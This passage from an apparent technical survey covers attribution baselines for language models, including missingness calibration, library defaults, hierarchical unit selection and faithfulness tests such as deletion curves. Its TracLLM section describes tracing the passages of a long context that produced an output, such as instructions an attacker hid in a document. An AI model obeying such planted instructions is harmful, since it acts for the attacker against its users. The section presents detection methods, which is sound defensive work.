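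They tested MCal on MedQA and MedMCQA, two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They removed words by replacing them with the string "UNKWORDS", at rates from 0% to 90%, and compared MCal with several other remedies. The table gives the average missingness bias:

| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| "UNKWORDS" without correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| deletion instead of "UNKWORDS" | 0.150 | 0.259 |
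| blocked attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| fine-tuning on texts with gaps | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| rescaling each class separately | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA. Deletion barely helped on one set of questions and made the bias worse on the other. Blocking attention worked well on MedQA but much less well on MedMCQA, so even a method that removes a word cleanly can leave an input that shifts the model's answers.

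The comparison with fine-tuning slightly favors MCal, because it used a separate correction for each removal rate. Sridhar and colleagues found that a single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining the model.

### Whether MCal removes real effects

MCal learns to correct the output for an altered text so that it matches the original prediction. If it always succeeded, explanations would be useless. For example, removing "fire" from "The charger caught fire" would not change the corrected output, so "fire" would get a score of zero.

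MCal receives only the logits, not the text, so two altered texts with the same logits get the same corrected output, whichever words are missing. It therefore can't restore the effect of "fire" in one message while leaving another message with the same logits unchanged. It can only apply a general rule to the logits, though that rule can still remove part of a real effect.

In an invented example, the target is the logit for "urgent" minus the logit for "routine", and it equals 4 for the full message. The true contributions are 3 for "fire" and 0 for "the". Suppose the placeholder lowers the target by 2 wherever it appears. The leave-one-out scores are then 5 for "fire" and 2 for "the". Adding 2 to the target for each altered text corrects the scores to 3 and 0.

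Now suppose that the placeholder is harmless, so the uncorrected scores are already right, at 3 for "fire" and 0 for "the". Many training messages have still lost words like "fire", so the model calls fewer of them urgent. MCal might compensate by adding 1 to the target for every altered text. The score for "fire" would then fall to 2, and "the" would get −1, as if it counted against urgency.

The mathematics of the fitting procedure makes this more than a remote possibility. MCal minimises the cross-entropy between the corrected probabilities and the original predictions. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each number in $b$ is zero, which means that

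$$\text{average corrected probability of class } c \text{ on altered texts} = p_c$$

The fit therefore brings the average probabilities back to the original shares of the classes, whatever caused the difference. Missingness bias is calculated from counts of predicted classes rather than average probabilities, so it needn't fall exactly to zero, but the method nearly guarantees a large reduction. The table shows that MCal works as designed, but it can't show that MCal removed only artefacts.

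The objection is weakest for data like that in the language tests, where the classes are answer letters and the correct answer to an exam question can have any letter. A model that increasingly picks "A" as words disappear is hardly responding to medical evidence, so restoring the original shares seems reasonable. The objection is much stronger for a fraud filter or a sentiment classifier, where the missing words may be the evidence for one class.

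The tests of explanation quality don't establish that the correction improves explanations. Sridhar and colleagues ran them only on brain scans, where LIME and SHAP did better after the correction on sufficiency, which measures how far the prediction falls when the model receives only the top-ranked features. But MCal is fitted to keep the original prediction on altered inputs like these, so sufficiency could improve even if the features were ranked at random.

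They also found that removing the top-ranked features changed the prediction less after the correction, and took this as a sign of robustness. One would expect the same result if MCal had weakened real effects.

For text, the evidence about explanations is a case study with GPT-4o-mini. In a question about a cancer drug's side effects, the correction increased the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and "pain" and reduced that of "suprapubic". This doesn't show that the model relied on those words, although the change looks sensible to a doctor. Sridhar and colleagues say the result needs expert validation and further tests of faithfulness.

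A useful test would be to insert "UNKWORDS" between the words of texts without removing any of the original words. Any shift in the predictions would then come from the placeholder, and a correction fitted to those texts would be much less likely to remove the effects of real words. Until someone runs this test, MCal is probably best used as one more variant in the sensitivity check. It is mildly reassuring if a word has the same rank and sign with and without the correction.

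MCal also needs the model's logits, so it doesn't work with an API that returns only text.

### Earlier evidence from images and tables

The most systematic comparisons of baselines don't concern text. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines for integrated gradients on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Random noise and averages over training images did well when the test removed the highest-scoring pixels, but all the baselines did about equally well when it removed a block around the centre of the scores. The article doesn't conclude which is best. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that two baselines can give most features different signs, but the article reports no such result, and its images show absolute values, which have no sign.

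Haug and colleagues applied four attribution methods to five tabular data sets, including spam emails and credit card fraud, with six kinds of baseline. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much the model's performance fell. All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. Constant values and averages over training data often did well. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, and values as far as possible from the input, often did little or no better than a random control.

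Uniform noise did well for photographs and badly for tables. Haug and colleagues hypothesize that baselines work better the more closely they follow the data, and that uniform values are too unlike real table rows. Both studies used tests that depend on how features are removed. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a baseline that worked on other data will work on prompts.

Models designed to accept missing values can also show missingness bias. XGBoost, a widely used method for building decision trees, can take a row with empty cells. In experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, leaving the cells empty instead of filling them with averages raised missingness bias from 0.10 to 0.21 on breast cancer data and from 0.11 to 0.29 on fetal heart monitoring data.

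### What to report about the baseline

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. Five items bear directly on the baseline. The right-hand column gives invented entries for a classifier of customer messages:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R3 | the baseline, or the collection it comes from and the number of samples | 200 routine customer messages |
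| R4 | what it means for a unit to be absent | a sentence from one of those messages takes its place |
| R7 | samples, random seeds and variation between runs | 500 orders, 10 seeds, standard deviation for each sentence |
| R9 | a measure of faithfulness and one of stability | fall in the urgency score after removing the top sentence; change in scores after small changes in wording |
| R10 | known problems that may apply | replacement sentences may contradict the rest of the message |

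Two other items, R1 and R2, cover the target and the units, which readers need in order to repeat the calculation with a different baseline.

However, a study could complete all ten items on the checklist with a single baseline and never discover that another, equally suited to the question, reverses its main finding. R3 requires researchers to name their baseline but not to try another, and the stability measures suggested for R9 mostly concern small changes to the input. Adding the rank correlations, shared top units and sign changes from a sensitivity check would close this gap.

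## Letting software choose the units and baselines

Before a sensitivity check can compare baselines, someone has to pick them and mark the units, which is manageable for one prompt but not for ten thousand. In 2023, Miglani and colleagues named fully automated selection as future work for Captum. The user would supply only a string, and the library would find suitable units and baselines.

According to its documentation, Captum still leaves most of the work of choosing units and baselines to the user. Captum's *Utilities* says that anyone who wants word or phrase units has to write the template and list the original values. Users can also supply baselines to replace those values; otherwise, Captum uses an empty string. The version 0.8.0 release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, mention caching and two more gradient-based methods for language models, but no automatic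 selection of units or baselines. A newer version, 0.9.0, is available from the library's download page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. Automation has gone further for images, where a Captum tutorial divides pictures into regions with a grid or with SAM-2, a model that outlines objects.

Captum also has defaults for plain text without a template. If the user passes a string and a tokenizer, every token becomes a unit and the baseline is token number 0. According to the documentation, this is commonly the unknown-word token, but it is the padding token in BERT's standard vocabulary and an exclamation mark in GPT-2's. With GPT-2, the default would therefore score "not" by comparing "The film was not good" with "The film was! good".

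### The default in the SHAP library

The SHAP library, another widely used tool, groups tokens automatically. Its default method for text, PartitionSHAP, divides a long input into clusters of tokens and gives every token in a cluster the same score, according to Monteiro Paes and colleagues. If "not good" forms one cluster, the reader can't tell which word mattered.

PartitionSHAP also produces a separate set of scores for each token of the response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added these scores across tokens, which for Shapley values gives the same result as explaining the sum of the log probabilities. They found no paper describing the method and had to study the code to learn how it handles a model that returns only text. In the library's summarization example, a second model supplies the missing probabilities, so the scores depend partly on a model other than the one being explained.

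Before relying on any such default, it helps to print a few of the altered prompts to see where the cluster boundaries fall and what the software puts in place of the missing tokens.

### Splitting text by grammar

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built their framework, MExGen, around linguistic units. It uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to find sentences and words. It finds phrases using spaCy's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. MExGen starts at the root of the tree, turns each branch of at most ten tokens into a phrase, and splits longer branches again. A second pass joins fragments that belong together, such as "to" and "the store". The user can exclude template text from scoring.

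MExGen scores sentences first and then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It can score units with leave-one-out or with C-LIME or L-SHAP, two variants of the usual methods that need less computation. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes at most three units at once and uses ten altered texts per unit. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing only units close to the one it is scoring.

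Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the framework on news summaries and on questions about a passage. They removed the highest-scoring text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. Higher numbers are better:

| Task and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-sentence summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| one-sentence summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
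| longer summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| longer summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in all five rows, although PartitionSHAP was allowed at least as many model runs as whichever of C-LIME and L-SHAP used more. Even leave-one-out, the simplest method, beat PartitionSHAP in three rows when using MExGen's units, so the units probably account for part of C-LIME's advantage. They don't account for all of it, because C-LIME also did better than Captum's version of LIME when Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave both methods the same units.

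It is less clear that readers want the finer detail. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred explanations that split the top sentences and 44% preferred whole sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How much the two stages save

For a hypothetical document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word needs 801 model runs, including one for the full text. Scoring the sentences first takes 41 runs, and then scoring the 60 words in the top three takes another 60, for a total of 101.

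C-LIME with ten runs per unit would need 8,000 runs for all the words. In two stages, it needs 1,370 runs, first 400 for the sentences and then 970 for the 60 words and the 37 sentences that stay whole. Using two stages cuts the runs by more than 80% with either method, and the reduction grows with the length of the document because the number of refined sentences stays at three.

### What the first stage can miss

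The second stage examines only the parts of the text that the first stage flagged. Suppose a fraud filter outputs 1 if a message contains both "gift card" and "codes", and 0 otherwise. An eight-sentence message mentions a gift card in sentences 1 and 5 and asks for the codes in sentence 8.

Removing either sentence 1 or sentence 5 alone changes nothing, because the other still mentions a gift card. Leave-one-out therefore gives sentence 8 a score of 1 and all the others 0. L-SHAP, with MExGen's settings, gives the same scores. It removes only sentences within two places of the one it is scoring, so when it scores sentence 1 or 5, it never removes the other.

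Exact Shapley values are 2/3 for sentence 8 and 1/6 each for sentences 1 and 5, but even 1/6 might be too low for the software to split a sentence into words. In its summarization experiments, MExGen refined at most three sentences, and only those whose rescaled scores passed a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. If the software rescales by dividing by the largest score, sentences 1 and 5 get 0.25 and stay whole. The word-level explanation then highlights "codes" but not gift cards, although the filter would pass a message without them.

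The analyst can detect the problem with one extra run that removes all the unrefined sentences at once. Only sentence 8 remains, and the output falls from 1 to 0. A large change like this means the unrefined text contains something important, so the analyst should refine more sentences. The test can still miss effects that cancel out, for instance when two unrefined sentences push the output in opposite directions.

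### Searching a very long context

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, narrow the search in more than two stages. Their software looks for the few passages in a long context that led to a particular output, such as an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. The user sets $K$, the number of passages to find, and the search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the passages into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than $K$ groups.
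2. Score each group, for example with sampled Shapley values.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, until every remaining group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and $K = 5$, the search scores 8 groups in the first round and at most 10 in each of the next five, so at most 58 in total. If each round samples 20 orders, that takes about 1,160 model runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages in 20 orders. The prompts also get shorter because the software leaves dropped groups out of later rounds.

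TracLLM's search took 645 seconds per output with Llama 3.1 8B on stories averaging 18,409 words, while ordinary Shapley sampling took 4,280 seconds. About 96% of the passages TracLLM returned contained planted text, compared with 93% for Shapley sampling.

A much faster method did almost as well on some of these tests. It gives the model one passage at a time as the entire context and measures how probable the output is. On a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it matched TracLLM's precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.77, and took 4 seconds instead of 404. It worked because each planted instruction could produce the output alone. When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that produced the output only in combination, the faster method found 14% of them and TracLLM found 95%.

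TracLLM can fail in the same kind of case if $K$ is too small. Suppose three passages in different groups are all necessary for the output, and $K = 2$. Each of these groups gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so the software keeps two and drops the third. No combination of the remaining passages can then produce the output, so all later scores are zero and the search continues at random.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage if $K$ is at least the number of such passages and either all of them are necessary or any one is sufficient. The gift card message fits neither pattern, since it needs sentence 8 and one of two others. Exact Shapley values would still rank the right three sentences highest, but the proof doesn't cover such cases in general.

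When the number of responsible passages is unknown, the user can remove the passages found and run the model again. If the output stays the same, the user repeats the search on the remaining text. With ten planted instructions and $K = 5$, this took an average of 2.11 rounds and found 80% of the affected passages.

TracLLM's final scores are useful for finding passages but not for measuring their contributions. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a group's effects across the sampled orders, then takes the highest result from three scoring methods. These steps help the search, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the target. An analyst who needs to measure contributions should score the selected passages again with an ordinary method.

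### Splitting programming prompts

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to choose the units. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, explains why a model wrote a particular piece of code or code summary. GPT-4.1-mini splits a written programming task into meaningful segments, and the software checks that joining them reproduces the original text exactly, so that the splitter can't paraphrase or omit anything.

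The check doesn't show that the segments make sense as units. In one of the examples the splitter is told to imitate, "Note that:" is a segment of its own, and another segment begins with "then checks each file". FeatureSHAP deletes segments, so it can produce a prompt in which no earlier step comes before "then".

For code, the tool uses a parser instead of a language model. The function's heading is one unit and each top-level statement is another, so a loop of thirty lines gets a single score. Deleting a statement can also leave later lines using an undefined variable. But the grouping makes exact calculation possible. In Vitale and colleagues' example, a 200-token prompt becomes 8 units, which reduces the number of combinations from $2^{200}$ to 256.

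One test of FeatureSHAP inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the prompts for which the model's output stayed identical. FeatureSHAP gave the sentence 1% to 5% of the total score on average, while random scores gave it 16% to 19%. In a harder test, the inserted text came from another prompt in the same benchmark. FeatureSHAP gave this text 0.9% to 3.5%, and GPT-5-mini, which estimated the scores without removing any text, gave it 1.4% to 3.1%. FeatureSHAP had the lower average in five of eight comparisons.

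Keeping only prompts with identical outputs makes the test easier, because it guarantees that removing the inserted sentence from the full prompt has no effect, and so part of the Shapley average is already zero. All the methods also scored the same units, so the results don't show whether a language model splits prompts better than a plain sentence splitter would.

### A trained explainer

Software can also learn to predict which sentences in a prompt influence a model's response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* splits prompts into sentences with spaCy and trains a small network on many prompts and the model's responses to them. Once trained, the network selects the influential sentences without running the model.

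This method still uses a baseline, but the choice is made during training. A second network learns to score how well a prompt and a response fit together, and the explainer learns from how that score changes when each prompt sentence is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. A fully removed sentence is therefore a zero, which the scoring network may not treat as missing text. The paper describes its results as observational, not causal, so a selected sentence is a good candidate for a leave-one-out test on the actual model.

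### What an automatic baseline optimises

To choose a baseline, software needs a quantity to optimise, and each candidate quantity reflects a different idea of what an uninformative input is.

One approach searches for an input with a neutral output. Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, which makes a classifier as uncertain as possible, has been tried on tables and images but not on text. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the people who use the model set the neutral value. If a fraud filter blocks every message that scores above 0.7, the neutral value is 0.7, and the attribution scores explain how far a message's score is from 0.7. This definition of neutral is better for anyone who has to act on the output. The method is for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, and its tests used synthetic and financial data.

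Another approach keeps real examples as baselines but gives more weight to those with neutral predictions. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues for a reference of this kind when the question is why a model's output differs from its unconditional prediction. One simple way to set the weights is

$$w_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(f(B_j) - c)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

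Here $B_j$ is a reference text, $c$ is the neutral output and $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from $c$. Suppose the neutral urgency of a customer message is 0.30, $h$ is 0.05, and three reference messages have ratings of 0.28, 0.35 and 0.90. Their weights are about 0.60, 0.40 and 0, so the weighted average rating is 0.31, compared with 0.51 without weights. For a message rated 0.90, the scores would add up to 0.59 with the weights and 0.39 without them.

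Hentschel's argument concerns Shapley values in general. This average over reference texts, like others, works best for text that follows a template. A neutral prediction still doesn't guarantee neutral content.

A third approach treats the baseline as a set of numbers and adjusts them to improve some property of the explanation, such as its simplicity. Take $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, neither variable has an effect alone and the pair has an effect of 1. With $(0.5, 0.5)$, each variable has an effect of 0.25 alone and the pair adds another 0.25. Software that minimizes the number of nonzero effects would therefore choose $(0, 0)$ over $(0.5, 0.5)$.

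But the baseline $(1, 1)$ is simpler still, because it equals the input and so there are no effects to explain. The designer has to rule this out by keeping the baseline some distance from the input, and that distance is another choice that affects the scores. For text, the learned values usually wouldn't match any token. MExGen, TracLLM and FeatureSHAP don't learn their baselines.

The last approach takes replacements from a language model and favours those that are probable in context. Researchers have tested it on text more than the other approaches, including in input marginalization and LIME-LLM, with mixed results. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in MExGen and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

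### Choosing a baseline by its own score

Letting software try many baselines and keep the one with the best explanation can be circular. If "best" means that removing the top-scoring unit lowers the target the most, and the software removes the unit by inserting the baseline, then each baseline is used to test its own explanation.

In "The charger caught fire", deleting "fire" lowered the urgency by 0.35, replacing it with a placeholder lowered it by 0.10, and replacing it with "dust" lowered it by 0.85. The software would choose "dust" because it produces the largest drop. But each drop is the leave-one-out score itself, so a larger drop doesn't show that "dust" represents the absence of "fire" better than the other options do. A search through the whole vocabulary might find a word that lowers the urgency even further, perhaps because it makes the classifier malfunction.

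The same thing happens with targets. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed explanations with several measures of similarity between responses, and each explanation generally did best when it was tested with the measure used to compute it. Pham and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared deleting words with replacing them with BERT's suggestions.

When many baselines are tried, the highest score is also partly due to chance. If 20 baselines are equally good and their measured quality varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring one will on average appear 0.09 better than it is. Repeating the test on new texts corrects this error but not the circularity, because "dust" would probably lower the urgency of other fire reports as well.

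It is safer to select baselines by properties that don't involve the attribution scores. Software can check what the model outputs for the baseline, how natural the altered text is, and whether a reader or another model can still guess the missing information. If a removal test is needed to choose between the remaining candidates, it should use a form of removal that none of them uses.

### What the user still has to say

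Captum's 2023 goal of starting from only a string isn't fully achievable, because the string doesn't show what the user wants explained. Someone who submits "The charger caught fire" may want to know why the classifier called it urgent instead of routine, or why it ranked above another complaint about the same charger. The first question calls for a baseline of routine messages, and the second calls for the other complaint as the baseline. Hentschel likewise argues that the attribution question should determine the reference data.

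One written sentence would supply most of what is missing. A language model could translate "Why is this more urgent than a normal complaint?" into a target and a list of baselines, and the user could correct them before the calculation starts. The rest can be largely automatic, provided that each step has a check:

| Step | Who does it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| state the question and target | user, with suggestions from software | the target changes between two texts that should get different answers |
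| separate fixed text from units | software | the pieces rejoin exactly, and each makes sense to a reader |
| propose three baselines | software | a person reads some altered texts; the model's output for each baseline is recorded |
| score the sentences | software | removing all low-scoring sentences together barely changes the target |
| refine the top sentences | software | removing the top-scoring words together accounts for most of the sentence's effect |
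| compare the baselines | software | rankings and signs agree, or the report names the baseline behind each result |

For the 40-sentence document, leave-one-out with three baselines needs 121 runs to score the sentences and, if all the baselines select the same top three sentences, 180 to score the words in them. Running the model on each baseline, on each text without its low-scoring sentences, and on each top sentence without its top-scoring words adds 15 runs. The total is 316, less than half of the 801 runs needed to score every word with a single baseline.

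## Checking an explanation by removing what it ranks highest

Two of the checks for automated explanations involve removing text. Removing all the low-scoring sentences should barely change the target, while removing the top-scoring words should change it a lot. Researchers also use these checks, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness respectively, to compare attribution methods when the correct scores are unknown.

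### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and deletion curves

Let $T$ be the set of units that an explanation ranks highest. As before, $X_S$ keeps the units in $S$ and takes the rest from the baseline. The two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(X) - f(X_{D \setminus T}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(X) - f(X_T)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top units lowers the target, and low sufficiency, because the top units alone nearly reproduce the target. Both numbers depend on how many units $T$ contains, so Hase and colleagues average comprehensiveness over removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and average sufficiency over keeping the same percentages.

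A deletion curve covers every size of $T$. The software removes the units one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the target each time. In this invented example, a classifier rates the urgency of a message with four sentences, A to D, and two explanations rank the sentences in opposite orders:

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed |
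|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, D, B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| B, D, A, C | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

With one sentence in $T$, the first explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Sentence C alone gives 0.70, as the second row shows after three removals, so the sufficiency is 0.20. The area under the curve summarises the whole row. It is 0.44 for the first explanation and 0.76 for the second. Lower is better because the target should fall early. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and puts back the highest-ranked units first. Reading the second row from right to left gives the first explanation's insertion curve.

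Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other when units interact. In the film review where either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a target of 3, keeping only "superb" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0, but removing only "superb" gives the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0. The scores are reversed for the fraud filter that needs "gift", "card" and "codes". Removing only "codes" lowers the target by 1, the best possible comprehensiveness, but keeping only "codes" also lowers it by 1, the worst possible sufficiency. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

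Sarpong and Commey list a third test, which checks whether the scores add up to the change in the target from baseline to input. As they point out, methods with completeness pass it trivially, so it can't help anyone choose between integrated gradients and Shapley values.

### Comparison with random sets

A comprehensiveness of 0.40 means little by itself, because removing almost anything from a text may lower the target. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random choices. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove the rest, and measure how much of the prediction remains, then do the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so useless scores should get about 50%.

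This comparison changes whether many explanations count as good. Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations that ranked steps in the written reasoning of ten large models. One rule counted an explanation as good if its ordinary score was above 0.5, and the other if its win rate was above 55%. The rules disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the explanation passed only the ordinary-score rule. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. Removing the top-ranked steps badly damaged the answer, but removing random steps usually damaged it more.

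They also tested explanations of seven language models on four English datasets, scoring tokens by attention or gradients and removing text by deletion. The win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 cases. Six of those 18 were above 47%, which is close to chance, but some were much worse. GPT-2's gradient scores won only 29.5% of comparisons on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In most of the bad cases, function words at the start of the sentence had the highest gradient scores.

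### The test needs a baseline too

Removing the top-ranked units requires something to put in their place, so the test has a baseline of its own. A linear model shows how much this matters. Let $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w = (2, 1)$ and $x = (1, 3)$, so the output is 5. Replacing unit $i$ with its baseline value lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i - b_i)$$

| Baseline | Fall after replacing unit 1 | Fall after replacing unit 2 | Ranking that does best |
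|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | unit 2 first |
| (−2, 2) | 6 | 1 | unit 1 first |

If an explanation ranks unit 2 first, its deletion curve is 5, 2, 0 with the zero baseline and 5, 4, −2 with the other baseline. The same explanation of the same model therefore wins one test and loses the other.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general result for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, which is the score that gradient times input assigns. Integrated gradients and occlusion from a zero baseline assign the same score, so all three methods are optimal under this test. If the test instead adds uniform random noise to a feature, the average size of the change depends only on $w_i$, and plain gradients are optimal. In both cases, the optimal methods make the same comparison as the test.

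Their experiments used images. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline. Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. An insertion curve starts from an image containing only baseline values, so a method could score well simply by making the image look normal again quickly. With deletion, about 80% of the score came from images that still resembled the training data.

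Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off among the usual baselines. Those that removed more information produced less familiar images. Filling the gap with a generated image didn't solve this, because the generator can put back the information that was removed. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it and that snow is removed, the generator fills the gap with more snow, just as BERT restored "hot" before "air balloons".

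For text, Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infilling, which replaces the removed tokens with tokens from other texts. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives the full text a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. Deleting the other words gives 0.72, so 79% of the 0.28 difference remains. Infilling them with random words gives 0.61, so only 39% remains.

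Their results for attention scores show how far the win rates can move, and that neither way of removing text is always the stricter one:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Most of the gaps were smaller than the first. Switching between the two ways of removing text moved the win rate across the 55% line in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

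Placeholders did far worse than deletion on GPT-2. The win rate for attention was 12.9% with the unknown-word token and 13.4% with padding, compared with 59.8% with deletion. Both placeholders were probably the end-of-text token, GPT-2's only special token, which would explain their similar results.

### When the ranking of methods survives

Changing the baseline doesn't always reverse the result of a comparison. Liu and colleagues developed Jacobian Scopes, three gradient-based methods that measure how strongly a small change in a token's embedding can affect the output. Semantic Scope measures the effect on one token's logit, Fisher Scope on the whole distribution over the vocabulary, and Temperature Scope on the model's confidence. They scored each method by how much the correct word's log probability dropped when they replaced the tokens the method ranked highest with zero vectors. In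 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope significantly beat the best of the older methods, which included integrated gradients and gradient times input.

They then repeated the test with visible padding tokens. A Scope had the best or joint best average in all 12 combinations, and its order relative to the older methods held on the Llama and Qwen models. It also beat integrated gradients on translation with Gemma-3 4B, its only clear loss in the first test.

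On the smaller Gemma model, however, the methods' scores barely differed in the padding test. On narrative passages, they ranged from 0.69 to 1.67 with zeros but were all 0.80 or 0.81 with padding, compared with 0.63 for randomly chosen tokens. The claim that a Scope wins everywhere therefore depends partly on differences of about 0.01. The agreement is good evidence for Llama and Qwen but little evidence for Gemma-3 1B.

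### Removing tokens with a probability

Deletion curves use only the ranking, so they treat scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the same as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Soft tests use the scores themselves, which must lie between 0 and 1. To test sufficiency, they keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replace it with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, they remove each token with that probability instead.

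The effect is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\left(\sqrt{P_j} - \sqrt{P'_j}\right)^2}$$

Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go. Then

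$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Higher is better for both, unlike for ordinary sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these tests. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with larger scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept about 80 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, apparently because they kept more of the text.

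Their correction, published in January 2026, raises all the scores for a text to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second only 1.07. For $\pi = 0.5$, the first method's scores need no change, while the second's need $\alpha = 1/2$, which takes the square root of each score and makes them identical to the first's. The test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and reports the area under the resulting curve.

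After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of nine methods on both Llama and Mistral, as they should in a sound test. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. On one of the two models, random scores averaged 0.499, level with integrated gradients and ahead of gradient times input at 0.493. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, random scores beat both methods. In the curves for short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the expected share was above one half.

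Huang and Chan aren't sure whether the models need more context at low shares or the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. A third possibility is that scattered zeros disturb the model whichever tokens they replace. The Hellinger distance measures any change in the output, including one caused by a malfunction. With one of the models, all nine methods scored above 1.5 on a set of yes-or-no questions, so partly zeroed texts moved the output further from the original than completely zeroed texts did.

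Those high values also affect which method scores best. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On the model with the extreme values, it would drop to fourth place without the yes-or-no questions. On the other, it led by 0.520 to 0.517. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of model layers Grad-ELLM uses on these same tests, separately for each dataset and model, which gives it an advantage over methods with fixed settings. The correction is sound, and anyone who uses soft tests should adopt it, but the evidence for Grad-ELLM is weaker.

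### Training a model on text with gaps

All these tests run the model on texts that may not have appeared in its training data. Hase and colleagues point out that the model's random starting weights can then affect how well an explanation does on the test, as well as the scores it assigns to input features.

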